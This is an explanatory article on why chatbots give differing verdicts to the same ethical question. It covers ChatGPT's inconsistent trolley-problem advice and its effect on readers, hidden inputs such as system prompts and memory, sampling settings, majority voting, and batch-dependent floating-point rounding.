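# Why language models give different answers to the same ethical prompt

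## What it means for identical prompts to get different answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer these models to the public as chatbots, and people ask them moral questions, including whether to report a colleague, whether eating meat is wrong, and whether one may kill one person to save five. If someone asks the same chatbot the same moral question twice, it may answer that an act is right and, a minute later, that it is wrong.

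### The trolley answers of December 2022

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked the chatbot questions such as whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They reset ChatGPT before each question so that nothing carried over from the previous conversation. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

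A week later, people in the United States each read one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". They then judged a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can save the five by diverting the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can save them only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Among those who judged the bridge version after reading advice attributed to ChatGPT, 63 percent thought pushing the stranger was right if the advice favoured the sacrifice, against 25 percent if it opposed it. For advice attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. Yet 80 percent of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without any advice. These results describe attentive readers,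 because they cover only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could afterwards say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found the effect again in a second bridge experiment, run in May 2023 with 1,269 people in the analysis and reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). After ChatGPT advised pushing, 70 percent approved of it, compared with 27 percent after ChatGPT advised against it. When the transcripts gave only the recommendation, without the supporting argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, not statistically different from the first pair.

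Neither experiment included people who got no advice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added that comparison in Japan, using arguments that GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, wrote for each side. Without advice, 50.5 percent of participants approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the stranger. Advice shifted judgments in the switch version but had no significant effect in the bridge version, where the effect on the American participants had been so large. The no-advice group was small (111 people) and took a somewhat different survey. Still, contradictory advice may not move everyone as much as it moved the Americans.

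In their preprint *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) wrote that the bot "would randomly argue" for or against the sacrifice in the trolley dilemma as they rephrased the question and continued asking. The wording changed, but the question was essentially the same. Rephrasing a question and repeating it are separate experiments, and they did both at once, which left open why the advice varied. By the time of their follow-up, Krügel and colleagues noted, ChatGPT reliably recognised the dilemma and no longer advised either way.

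The computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll also conflated sensitivity to wording with randomness. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), he attributed the contradictions to small differences in wording, then called the advice "essentially random" for practical purposes. But a model that is extremely sensitive to wording would not be random if it always gave the same answer to the same wording. Testing this would require asking each wording many times and comparing the counts. The 2023 paper doesn't report how many questions were asked or how many answers fell on each side. It shows that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice and that this advice influenced readers, but it doesn't establish what caused the contradictions.

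### How a model arrives at a verdict

The software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then uses its parameters, or weights, which are numbers it learned in training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software chooses one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the software chooses a token that marks the end of the answer.

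Suppose someone asks whether it is right to break a promise to a dying friend, and wants a yes or a no first. The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.35, with the remainder spread over openings like "It" or "That". If the software picks "No", then "No" becomes part of the text from which the model calculates everything after it, and a justification for "No" is the likely continuation. Had it picked "Yes", an equally fluent case for "Yes" would probably have followed. (Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The process is the same, but the fork may come earlier, somewhere in the reasoning.)

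The probability of one complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the input and the tokens before it:

P(answer | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | input, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A great many different answers amount to "yes, it is right". Add up the probabilities of all of them and the sum is the *verdict probability*, p: the chance that a given model, asked a given prompt under given settings, returns a given verdict. (If the software does something other than draw tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, the product has to use the adjusted probabilities.)

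Nobody can compute that sum in practice because there are far too many possible answers, so researchers estimate p by giving the model the same prompt repeatedly and counting its answers. For some models, outsiders have few other ways to estimate it. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return token probabilities to developers, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

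A pair of opposite answers is therefore weak evidence about a model. If the model, the input and the settings were the same both times, the pair shows only that p, the probability of a given answer, is neither 0 nor 1. It could be 0.5, making both answers equally likely, or 0.97, making one of them a rare exception. Keeping the model, input and settings the same is also harder than it looks.

### What the user types and what the model receives

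The message a user types is usually only part of the text the model processes. The *full input* can also include instructions from the provider, earlier turns of the conversation, stored facts about the user, and pages retrieved from the web.

The provider's instructions are called a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps place one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic updates it periodically. The updates do not apply to the API, the interface through which developers' own programs send requests to the model. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that the published text also omits the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

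Some of these instructions directly affect whether a user gets a verdict. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Willison found a passage that lets the model decline a request for a short response about contested figures and give a nuanced answer instead. A later prompt, for Claude Opus 5, tells the model to treat a dispute over export controls like any other current political topic, by giving a fair and accurate account "rather than sharing personal opinions". A developer who asks the same question through the API does so without those instructions. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API what model it was, he got a much less specific answer than the app's prompt is written to produce. His test shows that an answer can depend on whether the question goes through the app or the API, but because the question was factual, it doesn't measure how far system prompts shift moral verdicts.

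An earlier edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the current date as an example of what the system prompt supplies, and Willison observes that almost every provider includes the date. The same question typed on Monday and on Tuesday can therefore reach the model as two slightly different texts.

Stored information makes a larger difference between one user and another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what can affect a reply when the memory feature is on: past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Memory can also change the query ChatGPT uses to search the web, so two people who type the same words may get different web pages. Suppose two users ask, "Is it wrong to put my father in a care home?" One has spent weeks telling ChatGPT about her exhaustion as a carer. The other has a saved memory that he promised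 his father he would never do it. Although they typed the same question, the model receives different inputs, and it might even be reasonable for it to give them different verdicts.

Users can only partly check this. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal context under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. A temporary chat in the "unpersonalized" setting leaves out memories and custom instructions, but may still include limited safety-related context when the system classifies a situation as high-risk. Claude users can switch models mid-conversation, so the input may include answers another model wrote.

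### Which model is answering

The name on the screen does not show whether two answers came from the same model. A *snapshot* is a model version that the provider says it keeps fixed under one identifier. An *alias* is a name that the provider may later switch to a newer version.

An alias and a snapshot can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6", in the same format, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI calls each of these an update to the "chat-latest snapshot", but "chat-latest" is an alias in the sense used here because the model it points to changes.

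The *serving layer* between the user and the weights consists of the hardware, the batching of many users' requests into joint calculations, the safety filters, the routing of requests and the hidden instructions. It can change while a snapshot stays the same. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but says that the surrounding infrastructure, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, does change and occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. "Minor" is the company's own assessment, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights to confirm that only the infrastructure changed.

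### What counts as a different answer

Two runs of the same prompt often differ in wording, but they can still reach the same verdict. One answer may open with the value of human life and the other with a definition of utilitarianism, and both may conclude that the stranger should stay on the bridge.

Two answers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, such as that pushing the stranger uses him as a mere means or that a society allowing such acts would be frightening. Conversely, the style of reasoning can stay the same while its content changes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations for six dilemmas by stage of moral reasoning, a psychological scale on which the higher stages appeal to general principles. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The paper concludes that the models use the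 same rhetorical register whatever the problem. The measure is coarse, and two explanations can get the same score while citing quite different considerations. But a reader can't infer from a consistently principled tone that the verdict is equally consistent. People seeking advice seem to be influenced mainly by the verdict anyway, judging by the participants who followed a recommendation as readily without an argument as with one.

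A refusal is a separate outcome from approval or condemnation. When ChatGPT stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, it gave no verdict rather than reversing its earlier advice, which is what Krügel and colleagues had recommended for chatbots in 2023. If a prompt is run 100 times and 30 answers approve of an act, 10 condemn it and 60 set out both sides without deciding, the verdict probability for approval is 0.3. If a researcher discards the undecided answers, approval accounts for 0.75 of the rest, and the same model looks far more committed. Researchers studying reversals have to state which figure they are using and whether they count a move from "wrong" to "it depends" as a reversal.

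*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports an inconsistency rate of 78 percent in its most extreme settings, but that rate comes from comparing a model's answers to closely related cases, not its answers to the same question asked repeatedly. Researchers who want to study the effect of changing a prompt first need to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured this variation by running each scenario several times before interpreting the effect of any change.

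### Candidate causes

A model can give different verdicts on a word-for-word identical prompt for several reasons. The most obvious is random sampling, since the software commonly chooses the next token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. Small numerical effects in the servers can also alter the calculation between runs. The provider may have changed the model or the serving layer between requests, or added different hidden text to the same typed prompt. The human writing that models learn from also contains sincere disagreement about moral questions. This may help explain why the probability of a given verdict is near one half for one dilemma and near 1 for another, but it cannot by itself explain why a fixed model gives different verdicts on the same prompt.

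## How random sampling produces different verdicts

Random sampling can produce opposite verdicts even when the weights, the full input and the servers' arithmetic are the same in both runs. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace this kind of randomness to the decoder, the software that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. They explain that the model's own calculation gives the same result every time under controlled conditions.

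### From scores to a chosen token

At each step the model gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The *softmax* function converts them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

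pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and moves probability towards the top token, while a temperature above 1 does the opposite. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a vocabulary of four tokens has scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.637 at a temperature of 1, 0.869 at 0.5 and 0.453 at 2.

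Many decoders then discard unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling, or nucleus sampling, starts with the most probable token and adds the next most probable until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. (The "p" in the name is that threshold, not the verdict probability.) Either way, the decoder sets the discarded tokens' probabilities to zero and scales up the remaining ones until they add up to 1.

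Top-p sampling can change which verdicts are possible. Suppose a model answering a moral question assigns its first word these probabilities: "Yes" 0.60, "No" 0.35, "It" 0.03 and "That" 0.02. A top-p threshold of 0.9 keeps only "Yes" and "No", at about 0.63 and 0.37, and removes "It" and "That", which might have led to answers such as "It depends". A threshold of 0.5 keeps only "Yes", so the answer always starts with "Yes" even though "No" had a probability of 0.35.

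Finally, the decoder lays the remaining probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. If "yes" covers 0 to 0.70 and "no" covers the rest, 0.41 gives "yes" and 0.83 gives "no".

### What a seed fixes

The numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by its starting state. A *seed* sets that state, so the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. If the probabilities also match, two runs pick the same first token, so they start the second step with the same text, and so on to the end of the answer. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with code that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model. With the same seed and matching software on an ordinary processor, both copies should produce identical sampled text.

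Reusing a seed repeats the same random draws, but the model's probabilities can still change between runs. If any draw below 0.700 produces "yes" in one run and any draw below 0.699 does in the next, a draw of 0.6995 gives opposite verdicts with the same seed. The next section explains why commercial servers can produce small shifts like this.

Providers therefore make only limited promises about repeatability. In *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its APIs, OpenAI offers only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when a developer sends the same seed. A response can carry a fingerprint, a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI expects outputs to be mostly identical. Microsoft warns that raising the limit on answer length generally makes responses less repeatable, even with a seed.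 This is probably because each extra token is another point at which a small shift can change which token is drawn.

Reusing a seed can also mislead researchers. Someone who runs a prompt 100 times with one seed and gets "no" every time may have seen the same draw 100 times. To estimate the verdict probability, the researcher has to change the seed between runs.

### One question at several temperatures

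Take a model that must answer a moral question with one word and gives "yes" 0.70 and "no" 0.30 at T = 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 2.33, and its natural logarithm, about 0.85, is the gap between the two scores. The *reversal rate* is the chance that two independent runs give different verdicts. Here that happens if the first run gives "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

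2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42

At T = 0.5 the gap doubles to about 1.69. The probability of "yes" rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.69)), or about 0.845, and the reversal rate falls to about 0.26.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually takes the most probable token instead, which is called greedy decoding. The model in the example then answers "yes" every time, and the reversal rate is zero, at least if the calculation itself never varies.

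Greedy decoding doesn't change the scores, however, which are still only 0.85 apart. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 would produce the same unbroken run of "yes" answers. If the two scores were exactly equal, a greedy decoder would typically take whichever token came first in the vocabulary list, and it would do so every time. A researcher who tests only with greedy decoding therefore can't tell a model that barely favors "yes" from one that strongly favors it.

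### Why longer answers complicate the picture

Most answers to moral questions run to several paragraphs, and the verdict may come at the end. Many different texts can lead to each verdict, and their probabilities add up to the probability of that verdict. An early token can limit the model to one group of these texts before it states a verdict.

Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who padded his expense claims to pay for his child's medical treatment. To keep the arithmetic small, let the model make only two choices. It opens with the fraud (probability 0.55) or with the child (0.45), and then gives a verdict. After opening with the fraud, it recommends reporting the colleague with probability 0.70. After opening with the child, it does so with probability 0.10. Overall,

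P(report) = 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.43

The two openings are almost equally likely, so a small difference in the first draw determines which consideration the answer develops. That consideration strongly affects the verdict. Two runs that both open with the child disagree 18 percent of the time, while two runs that open differently disagree 66 percent of the time.

Temperature has a less predictable effect here than in the one-word example. The table applies the softmax formula to both invented models.

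| Setting | One-word answer: P(yes) | Reversal rate | Two-step answer: P(report) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.604 | 0.48 | 0.436 | 0.49 |
| T = 1 | 0.700 | 0.42 | 0.430 | 0.49 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.26 | 0.511 | 0.50 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.986 | 0.03 | 0.721 | 0.40 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the two-step model slightly less consistent. The verdict after each opening becomes more predictable. The probability of "report" rises from 0.70 to 0.845 after the fraud opening and falls from 0.10 to about 0.01 after the child opening. But the probability of choosing the fraud opening rises only from 0.55 to 0.60, so the model still chooses between the openings at close to even odds, and the verdict now depends more on which one it chooses.

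Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. Here it always starts with the fraud opening and then recommends reporting the colleague, a verdict that only 43 percent of answers sampled at T = 1 would reach. The greedy verdict can therefore differ from the one most sampled answers give.

The intermediate reasoning that many models write first, called a reasoning trace, adds a further stage. If r stands for one possible trace, the verdict probability is

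P(verdict) = Σ P(r) × P(verdict | r), summed over all traces r

Hydari and Iqbal point out that two traces may differ because a single different token was sampled near the start, so the difference doesn't show that the network itself chose between lines of thought at random.

This limits what a researcher can learn from the probability of the final word. After several hundred words arguing for reporting the colleague, a model may give "report" a probability close to 1. That probability depends on the trace already written, and another trace might have made "don't report" just as probable. The point where the answers diverge may also be in text that nobody outside the company running the model sees. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, Anthropic leaves the reasoning out of responses by default, and developers who ask for it receive a summary.

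### Which settings people can change

Temperature, top-p and seeds are API settings that people using ChatGPT or the Claude app normally cannot change. They can pick a model or ask the question again, and each time they ask, the model samples a new answer.

Developers have lost much of their control as well. OpenAI's API reference describes a temperature setting from 0 to 2 and an option to request several answers to one prompt at once, which makes it easier to estimate the probability of a verdict. But OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models may not accept every setting. According to its *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That level is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even with the models that offer it, a developer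 who wants to adjust the temperature apparently has to give up the reasoning.

Anthropic withdrew the sampling settings in stages. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted either temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, and says that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

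Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. The software developer Schmalbach (2026), citing Google's migration guide, reports on his blog that two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore all three settings. For research, this is worse than an error message, because a researcher could set the temperature to 0, receive sampled answers without warning, and conclude that the model varies under greedy decoding.

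The main setting that remains is *effort*, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. It doesn't control randomness, but changing it changes the distribution of reasoning traces that lead to a verdict. The default effort can differ between versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives the default as medium, down from high on Claude Opus 5, and says developers can no longer turn reasoning off. Someone who asks both models the same moral question without setting the effort is therefore comparing them at different effort levels.

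A developer who needs every user to receive the same reply can save one answer and send it each time. This works with any model, but every user then gets whichever answer the model happened to sample when the developer saved it.

### Majority voting

A less arbitrary way to stabilise a verdict is to run the prompt several times and return the most common answer. In the one-word example, where "yes" has a probability of 0.70, a vote over five runs returns "yes" with probability 0.84, and two such votes disagree 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for two single runs. Votes over 25 runs disagree about 3 percent of the time.

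Majority voting helps least when the two answers are almost equally likely. If "yes" has a probability of 0.52, a majority vote over 25 runs returns "yes" only 58 percent of the time, and two votes disagree almost as often as two single answers. The number of runs needed for a stable result grows quickly as the probability approaches one half.

The best-known use of voting is in mathematics, where the method is called self-consistency. The model samples several chains of reasoning, and the software takes the most common final answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this brought large gains on a set of school mathematics problems. Voting can work there because many chains of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones, so the right answer can be the most common even if the model often errs.

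Taking a majority vote over repeated runs amplifies whichever verdict is already more common, and nothing guarantees that the more common verdict on a yes-or-no moral question is correct. If one verdict is correct and the model gives it 40 percent of the time, a vote over five runs gives it 32 percent of the time and a vote over 25 runs about 15 percent. The runs use independent draws, but they share the same weights and input, and therefore any bias in them. A hundred runs provide good evidence of what the model tends to answer, but they don't amount to a hundred independent opinions about what is right.

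The vote can also give a different verdict from greedy decoding. In the expenses example, 57 percent of answers sampled at T = 1 recommend not reporting the colleague, so a large vote settles on that verdict, while the greedy answer is always to report him. Both verdicts are stable, so stability alone can't show which to trust.

Users also cannot tell from a verdict whether the vote behind it was 13 to 12 or 25 to 0, or whether the provider compared several drafts before answering. Hydari and Iqbal note that companies may add voting, search or a separate checking model around the main model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro mode" that applies more model work to a request and then returns a single final answer, but it does not explain what that work consists of.

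### Whether answers should vary

Joshi and colleagues argue that variability is worth keeping because a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, and reducing it to one answer per prompt discards information about the model's uncertainty. They report that models that look perfectly reliable in single, deterministic tests fail at a substantial rate when testers reword or reorder the prompts and sample repeatedly.

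The argument for sampling many answers is strongest for safety testing. Suppose a model endorses a seriously harmful act in 1 percent of its sampled answers to a prompt. A single greedy run will probably miss this, and repeating the greedy run won't help. A tester who samples 100 answers has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one endorsement.

Developers need repeatable answers to tell whether a software change altered a model's moral advice or the difference was due to chance. Auditors need them to reproduce a harmful answer they are investigating. Joshi and colleagues grant that identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits, but they disagree with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which they say treats unrepeatable output as a bug to fix.

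The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because answers can be repeatable without greedy decoding. On servers with controlled arithmetic, a developer can sample each answer with a different seed, record the seeds, and later reproduce every answer exactly, while still being able to study the whole distribution. The objection that fixed output hides uncertainty therefore applies to showing or testing only one answer, not to making answers reproducible.

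Joshi and colleagues want providers to aim for two other kinds of stability. *Distributional reproducibility* means that the proportions of different answers stay the same over repeated testing, and *semantic stability* means that the answer's meaning stays the same even if the wording changes. On an evenly balanced moral dilemma, a model can achieve the first without the second. If it condemns an act in half of its runs, month after month, it has perfect distributional reproducibility, but two people with the same problem will receive opposite advice half the time.

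A consistent verdict seems fairer than letting a random draw decide whether someone hears that reporting a colleague is right or wrong. But on a close question, a model that always took the same side would push all its readers in the same direction, since the trolley experiments found that a chatbot's recommendation can move readers' judgments. Random variation spreads that influence across both sides, but it leaves readers no better informed, because each person usually sees a single confident answer.

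The variation helps the person asking only if the reply includes it, for example in a note that the model's answers to this question split almost evenly. Even then, the split would need careful interpretation, because the same model answers "yes" 70 percent of the time at one temperature and 84 percent at another. An even split can also come from a chance choice of opening sentence as easily as from considerations of equal weight.

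## Why answers can differ even with sampling switched off

On most servers, greedy decoding doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even though it involves no random sampling. The model's scores vary slightly between runs because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other people are using the server.

### Why the order of addition matters

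Language models calculate with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the exact sum is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

The same thing happens in the number formats that models use. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds each small number in turn, the total rounds back down to 1 both times. In FP32,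 a 32-bit format that keeps more digits, both orders give the same total here, but FP32 also rounds, so the order can still change the total for other numbers.

### How other people's requests affect the scores

Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Text from one request doesn't enter another, but the size of the batch affects how the software adds numbers. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums. Doing this with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and then combine the subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

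Some operations on graphics processors (GPUs) give results that depend on which core finishes first, but a language model normally uses none of them when it calculates its scores. A common explanation for differing answers, which leaves out the batch, is that GPUs do many calculations in parallel and add the results in whatever order they finish, so rounding produces different totals. Horace He tested this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by having a GPU multiply the same two large matrices 1,000 times. The results were identical to the last bit, although the GPU was working in parallel and rounding throughout.

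A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same answers. But each user controls only one request in the set. The batch size changes with the number of other requests, so the result looks random to the user. This can happen on any kind of processor, not only on GPUs.

These servers lack *batch invariance*. *CoRun* (2026) defines a calculation as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever in the batch it sits. *Position invariance* is a weaker property, which requires only that a request's output stay the same when the request moves within the batch, provided the batch keeps the same overall shape.

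Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, checked the explanation with a control. They ran each text through a model twice on its own and then in a batch. The model's top choice of token never changed between the two solo runs. In one test, running the text in a batch of 32 changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

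Thinking Machines Lab tested how much these small changes can affect a model's answers by giving Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model computes the rest of each from a different text, and nothing makes them match again. Further splits among the 992 must account for most of the 80 versions.

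When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the server's standard kernels (the small programs that carry out each mathematical operation) with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused the differences, though the experiment used only one model and one prompt. The answers first diverged where some had "Queens" and others "New York City", which are compatible because Queens is part of the city. The experiment didn't measure how many of the 80 distinct answers made different claims.

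### Number formats, processors and batch sizes

Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch size. They ran four models with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems, using twelve combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of the answers diverged somewhere across the twelve combinations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

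Some of the differences changed whether the model got the answer right. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a handful of changed answers is enough to produce this spread. The reasoning models varied more than the others. They write much longer texts, and their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

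Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, followed the process from its first step by giving three smaller models film reviews and text messages and comparing the tokens they generated when only the batch size changed. One of the models doesn't work properly in FP16, another 16-bit format, so the FP16 figures cover only the other two.

| Format | Bits for a number's digits | First generated token differs | On different tokens by token 20 |
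|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 2.1% | 25% |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| FP32 | 23 | 0% | 0% |

The number of digits clearly matters, but studies disagree on whether larger batches increase or reduce variation. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, while *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found more with large ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and batches of 64.

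These results may all be right for the systems that produced them, because variation depends on which method of addition the software picks for a calculation of a particular shape. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, the variation vanished for 512-token texts at every batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, it returned for batches of 8 and 16, but not for 32. A researcher who tested only 512-token texts would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable.

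### Which token choices rounding can change

Fu and colleagues measured the probabilities rather than changes in the text. They ran multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test through four models on four types of GPU, 50 times for each setup, with other questions filling the rest of the batch. They compared the probabilities only up to the point where any run diverged, so every comparison used the same preceding text.

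About 90 percent of the tracked probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. Most of these tokens had probabilities near 0. Variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial for those between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the paper's abstract says 0.1 to 0.9). Model size made little difference.

The softmax function explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores shift by similar amounts whatever the probability. If only two tokens compete, and the gap between their scores shifts by a small amount Δg, the probability p of the leading token changes by roughly

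Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × Δg

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A shift of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525, but moves 0.99 only to about 0.991.

Under greedy decoding, however, a change in probability changes the token only if the shift is larger than the gap. In the earlier one-word example, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the gap was about 0.85. In a small model running in BF16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 99.9 percent of shifts were no larger than 0.375, which is the gap between probabilities of about 0.59 and 0.41. Under greedy decoding, rounding can therefore plausibly reverse a two-way choice only within a much narrower range of probabilities than 0.2 to 0.8.

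Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a reversal. In one run, the most likely token was "know", at 49.75 percent, followed by "have" at 43.91 percent. In another, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The gap between the two tokens' log probabilities had changed by only about 0.125.

With sampling switched on, rounding has less effect on the overall rate of disagreement. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.70 in one run, and rounding raises this to 0.72 in the next. The two runs disagree about 41 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent if the probability had stayed at 0.70. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the random draw. Rounding can still change an individual draw, and Fu and colleagues expect it to have a noticeable effect on sampled text.

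### What this implies for moral questions

If a model has to answer a moral question in one word, and "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference in their scores can reverse the answer. The answer might therefore depend on how busy the service is when someone asks. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.99, rounding should not change the answer.

In longer answers, the change can occur well before the verdict. In the earlier example of the colleague who padded his expense claims, the two openings had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a gap of about 0.20 in log-probability. Rounding in BF16 can cause a shift of that size. It would directly change only what greedy decoding mentions first, the child instead of the fraud, but the answer would then go on to advise against reporting him, the opposite of the usual verdict.

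A model's wording can also vary without changing its verdict. A model asked whether torturing someone for fun is wrong may word its answer differently from the second sentence onwards and still condemn the act every time. When answers are long, a case is clear if every likely line of argument leads to the same verdict.

Khatri provides some indirect support. He trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal numbers, for example, whether a film review was positive. When two runs had generated the same tokens, the classifier's prediction differed between them in no more than 0.15 percent of cases. This rose to 12.9 percent by the twentieth token when the tokens had diverged. The predictions therefore changed mainly because of the different text rather than the rounding itself. However, classifying film reviews and spam is very different from judging moral dilemmas.

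A brief search found no experiment that varies batching on moral prompts and counts how many verdicts reverse. The claim that rounding can change moral verdicts is therefore an inference from tests on mathematics, general knowledge and other material. A researcher could test it fairly easily by running the same dilemmas through an open model, alone and in batches, and then repeating the comparison with batch-invariant kernels.

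The closest evidence comes from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which put 100 moral scenarios to five models three times each, in two modes. Depending on the model and mode, the yes-or-no verdict varied on 0 to 7 scenarios. The ethical theory the model named as its basis varied more often, on 4 to 22. These ranges appear to cover all five models, although only the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models ran at temperature zero. Even for those three, the companies' servers might have differed between requests in other ways.

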